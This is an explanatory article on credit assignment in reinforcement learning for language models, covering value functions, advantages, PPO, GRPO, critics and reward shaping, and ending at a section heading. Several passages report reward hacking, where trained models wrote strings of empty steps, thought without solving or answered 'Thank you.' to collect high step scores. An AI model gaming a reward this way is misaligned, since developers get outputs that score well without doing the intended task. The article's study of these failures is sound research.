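# Whole-trajectory value estimates and single-step decisions in reinforcement learning for language models

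## How reinforcement learning trains a language model to reason

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Developers use it to train language models to work through problems in mathematics, programming and science at length before answering. The reward usually comes once, after the model finishes writing, and depends only on whether the answer was right. The training method must turn that one number into thousands of small adjustments, one for each piece of text the model wrote. Some methods use a second network, called a critic, to estimate at each point in the text how likely the model is to succeed. Researchers disagree about how well these estimates of overall success guide individual choices, and the disagreement depends on how a few terms are defined.

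### A problem, a response and a reward

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, digits, or punctuation marks. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each possible action.

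If the prompt is "How many positive divisors does 360 have?", the policy might factor 360 as 2³ × 3² × 5, add one to each exponent, multiply 4 × 3 × 2 and answer 24. The complete output is a *response*, also called a trajectory. The prompt plus everything written so far is a *prefix*. Researchers often group tokens into *steps*, each a stretch of text that counts as one decision, such as the line with the factorization.

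A checking program then compares the final answer with the known one and returns an *outcome reward* of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The reasoning before the answer doesn't affect the score, so a response that gets a factorization wrong and later corrects it can still receive 1, while a response that reasons soundly but slips in the last multiplication receives 0. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of reward to train two models on grade-school and competition mathematics.

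### Text generation as a decision process

The standard mathematical framework for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each, a rule for which state comes next, and a reward. Han and Hu (2026) describe the version for text in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. The state is the whole prefix. An action is the choice of the next token, which is appended to the prefix to form the next state. The process stops when the policy samples an end-of-sequence token or reaches a maximum length. The reward is zero for every token except the last, which receives the outcome reward.

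When a language model reasons without outside input, its current state and the token it writes fully determine the next state. If the policy writes "3", the next state is always the same prefix with "3" at the end, whereas a cup pushed by a robot may slide or tip over. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) identifies this as a key difference from the usual settings of reinforcement learning, because all the randomness comes from how the policy samples tokens. Zhang (2026) notes in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that once a model calls tools or browses the web, outside replies enter the text and make the transition random.

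Many applications of reinforcement learning also discount rewards, so a later reward counts for less than an immediate one. The papers on text generation discussed here don't discount rewards. *Hista and Numca* (2026), for instance, sets the discount factor to 1, so a correct answer after 20,000 tokens is worth as much as one after 200.

### Value, action value and advantage

Three quantities describe how well things stand at a prefix *s*. The *value* is the average reward the present policy would collect if it continued from *s* many times. Since the reward is 1 or 0, this average is a probability:

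$$V(s) = P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{the policy continues from } s)$$

The *action value* $Q(s,a)$ is the same probability after the policy has written a particular token *a* at *s*. The *advantage* is the difference between them:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

It measures how much better this token is than the policy's average choice at the same prefix.

As an invented example, suppose the policy has written "360 = 2³ × 3" and is about to choose the exponent of 3. It writes the correct 2 with probability 0.75 and a mistaken 3 with probability 0.25. After the correct exponent, it reaches the right answer 90% of the time. After the wrong one, it still does so 10% of the time because it sometimes corrects the mistake. The value before the choice is therefore 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70. The correct exponent has an advantage of 0.90 − 0.70 = +0.20, and the wrong one has an advantage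 of 0.10 − 0.70 = −0.60. Weighted by the probability of each choice, the advantages always sum to zero, because the value before the choice is the weighted average of the values after it.

Appending a token is deterministic, so the action value of a token equals the value of the resulting prefix. Kazemnejad and colleagues therefore write the advantage as the value after the token minus the value before it. At the last token, the reward replaces the later value. The value, action value and advantage all depend on the policy. For a policy that always rechecked its factorizations, the mistaken exponent would lower the value by far less than 0.60.

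### The policy gradient and the baseline

Training aims to raise the policy's average reward over all prompts, written *J*. The gradient of *J* is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that average fastest. It has a compact form:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gives to the token it wrote at position *t*, and $\nabla \log \pi$ is the direction that makes that token more probable. Updating with this formula raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. In the example, the wrong exponent appears a third as often as the right one, but its advantage is three times as large in magnitude.

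Exact advantages are not available in training, but the final reward can be used in their place. Han and Hu give an identity in which replacing every token's advantage with the reward of the whole response leaves the average update unchanged. The final reward, averaged over everything that could follow a token, equals that token's action value. The action value differs from the advantage only by $V(s)$, which doesn't affect the average update because it is the same whichever token the policy draws at that prefix.

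Numbers of that sort drop out of the average. Let *b* be any number that does not depend on the token drawn. Its contribution to the update at prefix *s* is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, b\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so they cannot all rise together. Subtracting the same number from the reward for every token therefore doesn't change the policy's average update, because the effects cancel when weighted by how often the policy picks each token. This number is called a *baseline*.

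A baseline reduces noise in training updates. If a policy solves a problem nine times in ten and the raw rewards are 1 and 0, nine responses in ten raise the probability of everything they contain, good or bad, and the failures contribute nothing. The useful signal is a small difference between large updates, so it takes many samples to detect. With a baseline of 0.9, each success gets a weight of +0.1 and each failure −0.9. The average update stays the same, but typical updates are much smaller, and each failure now has nine times the weight of a success.

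### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm from 2017, trains a policy together with a critic. The training program samples a batch of responses, and the critic estimates the value of every prefix in them. The program uses these estimates and the final rewards to estimate each token's advantage, and a setting called lambda determines how much weight the critic gets. It then updates the policy on the batch. As the policy changes, it no longer matches the version that wrote the responses, so PPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one and clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1. With a band of 0.2, PPO stops raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage once that probability has risen by a fifth. Versions for language models usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. According to *DeepSeek-R1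 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the critic is usually about as large as the policy, which adds substantially to the memory and computation that training requires.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, does without a critic. The program samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's own average:

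$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of response *i* gets the score $A_i$. If two of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each token scores about +1.73 in the two correct responses and about −0.58 in the other six. The group average is a Monte Carlo estimate of the value of the bare prompt, made by sampling several continuations and averaging their rewards. GRPO does not estimate the value of any later prefix. The group average also technically breaks the rule for baselines, because it includes the reward of the response being scored. Han and Hu show that this does little harm in a variant of GRPO that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In that variant, it only multiplies the update by (*G* − 1)/*G*, or 7/8 for a group of eight, and a slightly higher learning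 rate compensates for this.

### How a critic learns from final rewards

A critic for a language model often starts as a copy of the model itself. Developers remove the output layer that gives probabilities for tokens and put in one that produces a single number. During training the critic's parameters change so as to reduce the squared error that Kazemnejad and colleagues give as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\hat V(s_t) - G_t\big)^2\Big]$$

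where *T* is the number of tokens in the response, $\hat V(s_t)$ the critic's estimate at position *t*, and $G_t$ the sum of all rewards from that position onward. With an outcome reward, every reward before the last token is zero, so $G_t$ is the same at every position: the final reward. A correct response of 10,000 tokens supplies 10,000 training examples, all with the target 1, including any prefixes that end in a mistake which the policy later repaired. (Where PPO charges the penalty for straying token by token, the targets differ slightly from position to position.)

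Such a critic can still give different values to different prefixes of a response. The targets are equal within one response, but the critic fits many responses at once, and squared error is smallest when its prediction for a prefix equals the average target for that prefix. Suppose 1,000 responses all pass through "360 = 2³ × 3". Of these, 750 continue with the correct exponent and 675 of them end correctly, while 250 continue with the wrong exponent and 25 of them end correctly. The targets are all 1 in a response that ends correctly and all 0 in one that does not. The best predictions are 0.70 before the exponent, 0.90 after the correct one and 0.10 after the wrong one, the same values as in the earlier example.

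Real training provides far fewer than 1,000 responses per prefix. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question over all of training, and sampled responses soon diverge from one another unless they are very short. At most prefixes, the critic has only one response to learn from, plus whatever it can generalize from similar prefixes.

### How many decisions share one reward

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which decisions in a response caused its success or failure. The problem is much older than language models, but it gets harder as responses get longer, so long reasoning has made it pressing. Zhang counts 56 papers, published between January 2024 and July 2026, with methods for assigning credit in reinforcement learning for language models.

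Guo and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. It wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, with fewer than 7,000 on the simple ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering, averaged 711 tokens on the same problems. Later models write more. The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) compares five reasoning models, whose average output ranged from 13,000 to 24,000 tokens on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, and from 18,000 to 45,000 on a collection of olympiad-style problems.

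Easier problems take fewer tokens. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) reports that eight models averaged between about 2,100 and 6,000 tokens on Indian university entrance exams. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) gave models research-level problems, most of them unsolved. Averages ranged from about 20,000 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the hardest problems to 84,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 on the easiest. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) tested its most intensive reasoning mode on knowledge and reasoning tasks with a limit of 384,000 tokens for the prompt and response combined.

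These figures come from tests of finished models. Responses during training can be shorter, since developers often limit length to save computation, as DeepSeek did with V3.2. V3.2 still averaged 16,000 tokens per problem on the 2025 AIME. In training, a response of that length would receive one reward of 0 or 1 for 16,000 token choices. Grouping the text into steps of 40 tokens would still leave 400 decisions.

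## The claim that values and decisions do not match

A critic seems like the natural remedy when 16,000 token choices share one reward. *VAPO* (2025), by the Seed research team of the Chinese company ByteDance, argues that a good critic can trace how each action affects the later reward, which critic-free methods cannot do. The team used VAPO, a version of PPO for long reasoning, to train a 32-billion-parameter model. It scored 60.4 on the 2024 AIME, against 5 for ordinary PPO and about 50 for DAPO, a critic-free method.

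Less than two months later, Shao and Cheng (2025), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*, asked whether VAPO's critic can guide single steps. They accept the benchmark results but worry that an estimate of overall success may not translate into good choices of the next token. They call this a "misalignment" between global value and local policy decisions.

Their paper is purely theoretical, and most of its claims are qualified with "may" or "might". Shao withdrew it three days after it appeared on the preprint server arXiv, with the comment "Bad experiments, lacking sufficient references", although it contains no experiments. Shao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had used the same title in May for a list of open questions about VAPO. That list does not include the mismatch between values and decisions. A Hugging Face listing marks the May paper as withdrawn too.

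So where the argument appeared gives it no authority. The complaint behind it is common, though. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues write in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) that conventional critics often fail when rewards are sparse and reasoning is long. Manvi, Hong and colleagues ask in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) why values have proved less useful for language models than in older applications of reinforcement learning. Shao and Cheng are useful mainly because they list several possible causes together.

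### The argument in four premises

Shao and Cheng spread their points over ten short subsections, some of which overlap. Four premises carry the argument.

1. A value describes the whole remainder of a response, while the policy chooses one token. In the factorization example, the value after "360 = 2³ × 3" is 0.70. That number shows that the policy is in a promising position, but not whether it should write 2 or 3 next. Shao and Cheng add that the choice stays unclear when several possible tokens all lead to prefixes with high values.

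2. With one distant reward, successive values differ by little. The critic's signal about a token is the change in its estimate, and the estimates on either side of the token predict the same final reward. If the value climbs from 0.5 to 1 over 16,000 tokens, the average change is about 0.00003 per token, and an error of 0.01 in the critic's estimates would be some 300 times larger. Shao and Cheng expect the signal to be weakest for early steps, whose effect on the outcome lies furthest away. They also call the value change a "blunt instrument": a small rise could come from a crucial deduction or from a slightly better turn of phrase.

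3. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, but a single logical error can ruin a solution. In the invented example, "360 = 2³ × 3²" and "360 = 2³ × 3³" differ by one character, yet their values are 0.90 and 0.10. A critic that treats similar texts alike might put both near 0.70 and so miss the mistake. Shao and Cheng suggest that training can make this worse, because a critic may forget sharp local differences once the policy seldom visits the prefixes where they occur.

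4. Predicting success is not the same as guiding the steps towards it. Shao and Cheng compare the value function to a critic who can judge a performance only after it has ended and has little advice to give while it is under way. A direct solution and a meandering one earn the same final reward, so the critic's training targets contain no trace of the difference. (Shao and Cheng write their formulas with a discount factor, which would favour the shorter solution, but VAPO sets that factor to 1.) They also doubt that values help a policy find new approaches. If the policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, nearly every prefix has a value close to zero, and the estimates offer little sense of direction.

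Shao and Cheng conclude from these premises that VAPO may be unable to use its long-range estimates for fine-grained guidance. VAPO adjusts the balance between the critic and the final reward according to response length, but they argue that no such adjustment can supply information missing from the differences between values. They suggest looking instead at separate values for subgoals, rewards for intermediate steps, and methods that estimate each action's effect.

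### Other problems with similar names

"Mismatch" and "misalignment" are overworked words in this field, and three other problems often go by them.

Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, points out that most training rewards are proxies, such as unit tests for working code and user ratings for helpful conversation. Models learn strategies that score well on the proxy without doing what the developers wanted. A perfect critic wouldn't help, since it would only predict the wrong reward more accurately. Shao and Cheng blur the distinction between errors in the reward and errors in the critic when they note that a contradiction early in a proof invalidates everything after it. If such a proof still receives a 1 for its final answer, the critic is correct to predict a 1, and the error is in the reward.

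A mismatch can also come from the software, because developers usually generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute the updates with another. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two programs load the same parameters but give the same token slightly different probabilities, because they differ in details such as numerical precision and the order of additions. The gap is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, because a tiny numerical difference can switch the choice of sub-network. As a result, an update can improve the model as the training program computes it and still make the deployed model worse, which Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) call "objective misalignment" in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*. They work with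 GRPO, which has no critic, so this problem does not depend on value estimates.

AI misalignment usually means that a system's goals conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. Shao and Cheng's argument does not bear on this kind of misalignment, because both quantities they compare, the value and the benefit of a single token, refer to the same reward. The quality of the critic can affect how quickly and stably a policy learns a task, whether that task is harmful or exactly what its developers intended.

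### Three readings and the evidence for each

Even without these confusions, the four premises do not all support the same conclusion. Values might be the wrong kind of quantity for choosing tokens, which would call for replacing the critic. They might be the right kind but badly estimated, which would call for improving it. Or they might be exact and still guide learning poorly, which would call for changing what the critic predicts.

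The wrong-quantity reading relies mostly on the first premise. If this reading is correct, the mismatch would persist even with a perfect critic, so mathematics can settle the question but measurements of real critics cannot. A pair of problems with identical values at every prefix but different best tokens would strongly support this reading, because no method that used only values could then tell the right token from the wrong one. A derivation of the correct update for each token from exact values would count against it.

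Any such test first needs a definition of "the benefit of a token". Zhang warns against lumping predictive value and causal contribution together as "credit", and asks researchers to specify the alternative action, the policy that continues afterwards and the reward. In the factorization example, the benefit of the correct exponent is 0.20 compared with the policy's average choice, and 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 compared with the wrong exponent. Both figures are correct, but someone who expects one and gets the other could easily conclude that values are misleading.

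Training results are harder to interpret. In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether PPO's instability comes from splitting a response into token-level decisions or from the difficulty of estimating values. Their method treats the whole response as one action, and its critic estimates only the chance of solving the prompt. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it averaged 48.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 44.1% for ordinary PPO. They take this as support for abandoning token-level values, but the difficulty of estimating values would explain the result equally well, because PPO with an inaccurate token-level critic would score lower even if exact token-level values were ideal.

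The estimation reading rests on the second and third premises, which have to be tested by measurement. Researchers can sample many continuations before and after a step and compare the change in success rate with the change in the critic's estimate. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this at fixed points within responses in *TPPO*. In one of their examples, a model correctly reached sin²*x* = 0 and then wrote that *x* = 0 was the only solution, although every multiple of π is a solution. The sampled success rate fell by 0.992, while the critic's estimate rose by 0.036. One example proves little, but frequent errors of this kind would support the estimation reading, especially if better estimates improved training with the same reward and algorithm. Close agreement between the changes in critics' estimates and in sampled success rates would count against it.

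This test must compare changes in value within a response, because a critic can look accurate overall just by distinguishing hard prompts from easy ones. A critic that assigned each prompt's average success rate to every prefix of every response might have a fairly low squared error, yet it would predict no change in value at any token. *Hista and Numca* describes ordinary PPO critics as drifting towards something like this. Sampling error also limits the test. With 64 continuations from a prefix whose true value is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.06, which is far too large to detect the tiny changes that the second premise describes.

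People who favour the estimation reading disagree about why estimates go wrong. Manvi and colleagues blame a lack of information. A critic's estimate must reflect both what a correct answer looks like and how this particular policy will behave from here on, but training targets that barely vary within a response provide little information about either. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, suspect a limit on what the critic can compute. An ordinary critic produces its estimate in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. The paper cites a theoretical construction in which calculating values is as hard as any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, and most complexity theorists believe that such a pass cannot solve all of those problems. If this limit matters in practice, making critics larger should help little unless they can also reason in several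 steps before giving an estimate. In Shan and colleagues' experiments, ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters ended up with similar errors, which fits their explanation, although a lack of information could produce the same pattern.

The reading that values are a poor guide to decisions comes from the fourth premise, that values depend on the present policy, which may be bad at something worth learning. Suppose that, at some point in a counting problem, a model can either list all the cases, which leads to the right answer 40% of the time, or use a general formula, which works 5% of the time because the model keeps misapplying it. Listing the cases has the higher value, even when the values are exact. With practice, the formula might succeed 90% of the time, but updates based on the present values make the model less likely to practise it.

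Testing this requires removing as much estimation error as possible. Researchers would sample enough continuations to get nearly exact values, train one policy on them, and train another from the same starting point on a different signal. If the policy trained on near-exact values were worse after the same number of updates, that would support the reading that values are a poor guide to decisions. If it did as well or better, that reading would be much weaker. The comparison should hold the number of updates fixed rather than the total computation, because near-exact values take so much sampling that a method using them could lose at equal computation even if its guidance were excellent.

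## What exact values would tell the policy at each token

Shao and Cheng's first premise is that a value describes a whole continuation, while the policy chooses one token. We can test this without measuring any real critic by supposing that a critic gives the exact value of every prefix.

### A token's advantage is a change in value

Before the end of a response, a token's advantage equals the change in value because appending a token *a* to a prefix *s* can produce only one new prefix, *s′*. Knowing that the policy wrote *a* at *s* is therefore the same as knowing that it has reached *s′*. With no reward for the token itself and no discounting, the average final reward *R* is the same in both descriptions:

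$$A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s,a] - V(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s'] - V(s) = V(s') - V(s)$$

The difference between two successive values equals the weight that the policy gradient puts on the token. This no longer holds when the next prefix also depends on something outside the model, such as the pages returned by a search query. The action value is then the average value over the possible results, so the change in value after one result reflects both the quality of the query and luck in which pages came back.

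The changes along a response also add up to something simple. Let $s_0$ be the prompt and $s_t$ the prefix after *t* of the response's *T* tokens. At the last token the reward *R* takes the place of the next value, so the sum is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-2}\big[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big] + \big[R - V(s_{T-1})\big] = R - V(s_0)$$

Every value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The same is true within any stretch of text, so the change in value over a whole step is the sum of the changes over its tokens.

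As an invented example, suppose a problem asks for the last two digits of 7¹⁰², and the policy solves it 40% of the time. In one response it makes a mistake and catches it:

| Step | What the policy writes | Value afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | | 0.40 | |
| Set-up | The last two digits are the remainder on division by 100. | 0.42 | +0.02 |
| Key idea | 7⁴ = 2401 leaves remainder 1, so the remainders repeat every four powers. | 0.85 | +0.43 |
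| Slip | 102 = 4 × 25 + 3, so 7³ gives the answer. | 0.10 | −0.75 |
| Slip caught | 4 × 25 is only 100, so 2 is left over, and 7² gives the answer. | 0.90 | +0.80 |
| Answer | 49 | 1 (the reward) | +0.10 |

The changes in value sum to 0.60, which is the reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.40. This is how much better the response did than the policy's average, and the changes divide it among the five steps. The slip gets a large negative share even though the response ends correctly. In a failed response, the changes would sum to −0.40 regardless of the steps taken. Since 40% of responses succeed and 60% fail, the sums average to zero.

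Changes this large also occur in real responses. In *TPPO*, Wang and colleagues sampled continuations around a correct step in a counting problem, "Choose 2 of the remaining 4", and found that the step raised the success rate by 0.430. Kazemnejad and colleagues show a response with one decisive step, after which the model always finished the solution correctly.

### The same change in log-odds

Wang and colleagues also write the change in a form that ties it more closely to the token. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Bayes' rule gives the probability of success after token *a*, and the probability of failure:

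$$V(s') = \frac{V(s)\,P(a \mid s, R=1)}{P(a \mid s)}, \qquad 1 - V(s') = \frac{(1-V(s))\,P(a \mid s, R=0)}{P(a \mid s)}$$

Here $P(a \mid s, R=1)$ is how often the policy writes *a* at this point among the continuations that end correctly, and $P(a \mid s, R=0)$ is how often it does so among those that fail. Dividing the first equation by the second removes $P(a \mid s)$, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

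$$\log\frac{V(s')}{1-V(s')} - \log\frac{V(s)}{1-V(s)} = \log\frac{P(a \mid s, R=1)}{P(a \mid s, R=0)}$$

A token changes the log-odds of success by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in successful continuations to its probability in failed ones. The same is true of a step, because the changes from its tokens add up.

In the example, 420 of 1,000 continuations from the end of the set-up succeed and 580 fail. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 contain the key idea, and 255 of these succeed and 45 fail. The key idea then appears in 60.7% of the successful continuations and 7.8% of the failed ones, a ratio of about 7.8. The odds of success before the key idea are 0.42/0.58, or 0.72. Multiplying them by this ratio gives 5.67, which corresponds to a value of 0.85. The key idea shifts the log-odds by about +2.1, the slip by −3.9 and the correction by +4.4. The final answer has no finite shift,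 because no failed continuation contains it.

This weakens the contrast between global values and local choices. The ratio concerns one choice at one prefix, yet it fully determines how the forecast for the whole response changes. (The identity holds for the exact values of a fixed policy. Wang and colleagues build a critic around it, but they note that nothing forces the critic's outputs to match the true ratios.)

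The log-odds form also shows that the size of a value change depends on the starting value. On a problem the policy solves once in a thousand attempts, an idea with the same ratio of 7.8 would raise the value from 0.001 to about 0.008. The policy gradient uses the change in probability, not the shift in log-odds, so this idea would get about a sixtieth of the weight of the key idea in the example. This small weight is correct for raising the current success rate, but it supports Shao and Cheng's complaint that values give little direction on problems the policy almost never solves.

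### What a single value leaves open

After the set-up, suppose the policy chooses among three approaches. It finds the repeating pattern 30% of the time, which leads to a value of 0.85. It squares repeatedly 20% of the time, which leads to 0.50. The other 50% of the time it multiplies by 7 over and over, which leads to 0.13 because it usually makes an arithmetic mistake. The value before the choice is the weighted average of these three values, 0.42.

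Shao and Cheng are right that this 0.42 does not rank the approaches. The value would also be 0.42 if all three succeeded 42% of the time. Ranking them requires the values of the alternatives, which an exact critic could provide if the training program appended each candidate and evaluated the result. But a language model has at least tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so training normally scores only the one the policy sampled.

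The policy gradient doesn't need to rank the approaches. It compares the sampled approach with the average of 0.42, so the pattern gets +0.43, squaring +0.08 and repeated multiplication −0.29. An update can therefore make a second-best choice more likely, as happens here with squaring. The average rises as the policy improves. If the policy later uses the pattern 70% of the time, squaring 20% and multiplication 10%, the average is 0.71 and squaring gets −0.21. The update never compares the approaches directly with each other, but the value before the choice reflects all of them because it is the average of their values, weighted by how often the policy uses each.

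Having several tokens that all lead to high values is also less of a problem when the values are exact. If two tokens lead to the same value, the policy succeeds equally often after either, so neither is a wrong choice as far as the reward goes. If they lead to values of 0.85 and 0.84, the first is better, but an ordinary critic could easily get the order wrong through estimation error.

The value after a token is the chance of success if the present policy continues from there. If "best" means the highest such chance, two problems with identical values at every prefix must have the same best tokens. A different token might be best for a more capable policy, and the present policy's values may not identify it. Exact values also don't explain why a step helped. The step with the key idea would still get +0.43 if a lucky phrase had caused the gain, though the policy gradient doesn't use an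 explanation.

### Correctness that depends on the whole history

Shao and Cheng also object in principle that whether a solution is right can depend on everything in it, and not reduce to a sum over steps. In their example of a proof with an early contradiction, adding up value changes might seem to misrepresent the reasoning.

They grant in the same passage that the text so far can serve as a Markovian state, meaning that predicting what follows requires nothing earlier than that state. This answers the objection, because the prefix contains every earlier token and its value can depend on those tokens in any way. The changes in value add up because of the cancellation, which works for any sequence of numbers and requires no assumption about logic. In the example, the correction raises the value by 0.80 only because the slip comes before it. Had the policy divided 102 by 4 correctly the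 first time, a sentence confirming the remainder would have changed the value very little.

A trained critic may still fail to use the whole prefix. Shao and Cheng suggest that it may not distinguish between long histories that differ in a crucial early detail, and so may give them similar values. If that happens, the critic's estimates are wrong, because the true value depends on that detail.

### Why values should not be paid out as rewards

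Exact values can train the wrong behavior if they are used as rewards. An advantage directly multiplies the update for one token, whereas the usual algorithms credit each token with the sum of all rewards that come after it. A developer who wants to give feedback at every step might use the value of each prefix as a reward. In the example, the five rewards would be 0.42, 0.85, 0.10, 0.90 and 1, for a total of 3.27. A response that skipped the slip and went straight from 0.85 to 0.90 would total only 3.17. The policy would get more reward for making the mistake, and it could get about 0.42 more each time it repeated the set-up.

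In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem with scores similar to values. They sampled eight continuations from each step of many solutions and labelled the step correct if any of the eight reached the right answer. They trained a scoring model on these labels, then used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rewarding it with the score of every step as well as a reward for the final answer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model's accuracy was 24.90% before training, 30.58% after training with the final reward alone, and 11.16% after one pass through the data with the step scores added. The model had learned to write long strings of short, empty steps. In one response, headings such as "Establish formula" scored between 0.93 and 0.98 each, and the total for the response was 146.42.

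Gao and colleagues then rewarded each step with its own score minus the score of the next step. This has the opposite sign to a value change, but the intermediate scores still cancel. The rewards from any step onward add up to that step's own score, so adding extra steps later doesn't increase the total. Accuracy no longer collapsed and recovered to 30.68%, though this is too close to the result with the final reward alone to count as an improvement. A version that also capped high scores reached 31.44%.

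Rewarding each action for the change in value it produces does not alter which policies are optimal. This follows from a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999, which covers any function of the state, called a potential. Adding the potential after an action minus the potential before it to each reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, provided the potential is zero once the episode has ended. *TACO* (2026) applies this to a language model that calls tools, with a potential that records whether the model would answer correctly at a given point. The paper uses the theorem to support the general form of the bonus, but not as a guarantee for the whole method, which rescales scores within groups of responses and only approximates the value.

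*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy that goes round in a loop may receive positive rewards on the way, but can't increase its total, which depends only on where it starts and ends. The +0.80 for catching the slip therefore gives the policy no reason to make slips on purpose. The slip and the correction together add up to −0.75 + 0.80 = +0.05, the same as going from 0.85 to 0.90 directly.

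Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a more general result about advantages. Fix any policy μ, and pay another policy π the advantage, under μ, of each action it takes. The average total that π collects is

$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi) = J(\pi) - J(\mu)$$

where *J* is the average true reward. Since *J*(μ) is the same for every π, the policy that collects the most advantage is also the one with the highest true reward. For text this follows from the cancellation, because μ's value changes add up to the final reward minus μ's value of the prompt, whichever policy wrote the response. The proof also covers tasks with random transitions. The policy μ may be the one in training or a different one, and it need not be good. With estimated advantages the guarantee weakens: the possible loss of reward grows with the estimation error and with the number of steps.

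They also prove that action values lack this property, using a task with two choices. The first choice leads to *b* or *c* and pays nothing. At *b*, the good second action pays 1 and the bad one pays 0. At *c*, the good action pays 2/3 and the bad one pays 1/2. The best policy goes to *b* and collects 1. Now let μ be a policy that goes to *b* but always takes the bad second action. Under μ, going to *b* has an action value of 0 and going to *c* has an action value of 1/2. The sums for a policy that always takes the good second action are:

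| First choice | True reward | Sum of action values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| *c* | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A policy that maximizes the sum of action values goes to *c* and loses a third of the reward. The action value of going to *c* already includes the 1/2 that μ would collect there, and the action value at *c* counts it again. Both routes have two steps, so padding isn't the cause. The advantage at *c* adds only the further 1/6, so the totals match the true rewards. In text, an action value is the value of the next prefix, so this counterexample applies directly to using values as per-token rewards.

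### When training adds up step scores

Many step scores used in practice are neither values nor advantages. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a scoring model on human labels that mark each step of a solution as correct or incorrect, and used its scores to train three models with a method they call PURE. A correct step can leave the chance of success unchanged, so these scores do not cancel along a response as changes in value do.

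When Cheng and colleagues credited each step with the sum of all later scores, training of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math collapsed at update 25. Its average on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 39.5 before training to around 30 by update 80. Adding a final-answer reward on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse, which happened because the updates taught the model to think about the problem without solving it. In one training response, three steps of general thinking received totals between +0.82 and +2.54, while the six solution steps that followed, which contained several mistakes, all received negative totals. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey that cites both Cheng and colleagues and Gao and colleagues, lists thinking without solving and meaningless repetition among the common ways in which models exploit flawed rewards.

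PURE replaces the sum of step scores with their minimum. Each step up to the worst one gets that step's score, and later steps get roughly nothing, so extra high-scoring steps no longer raise the total. With this change alone, the model averaged 49.3, against 48.3 for training on final answers only, and it needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. Adding final-answer rewards on a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3. Nearly all of that gain comes from one benchmark, based on the 2023 AMC competition, where this version scored 82.5 and the other two scored 60.0.

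The minimum delayed the exploitation of step scores but did not end it. With step scores alone, rewards for correct answers dropped sharply at update 270 while the step scores kept rising. The model had begun giving replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. The scoring model reads a response from left to right and can't detect that no solution will follow, so it gave these replies high scores. Value changes with the true reward at the end would not have this flaw. On a problem with a starting value of 0.40, a response that stopped at "Thank you." would receive a total of −0.40.

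### How much the final reward can teach about steps

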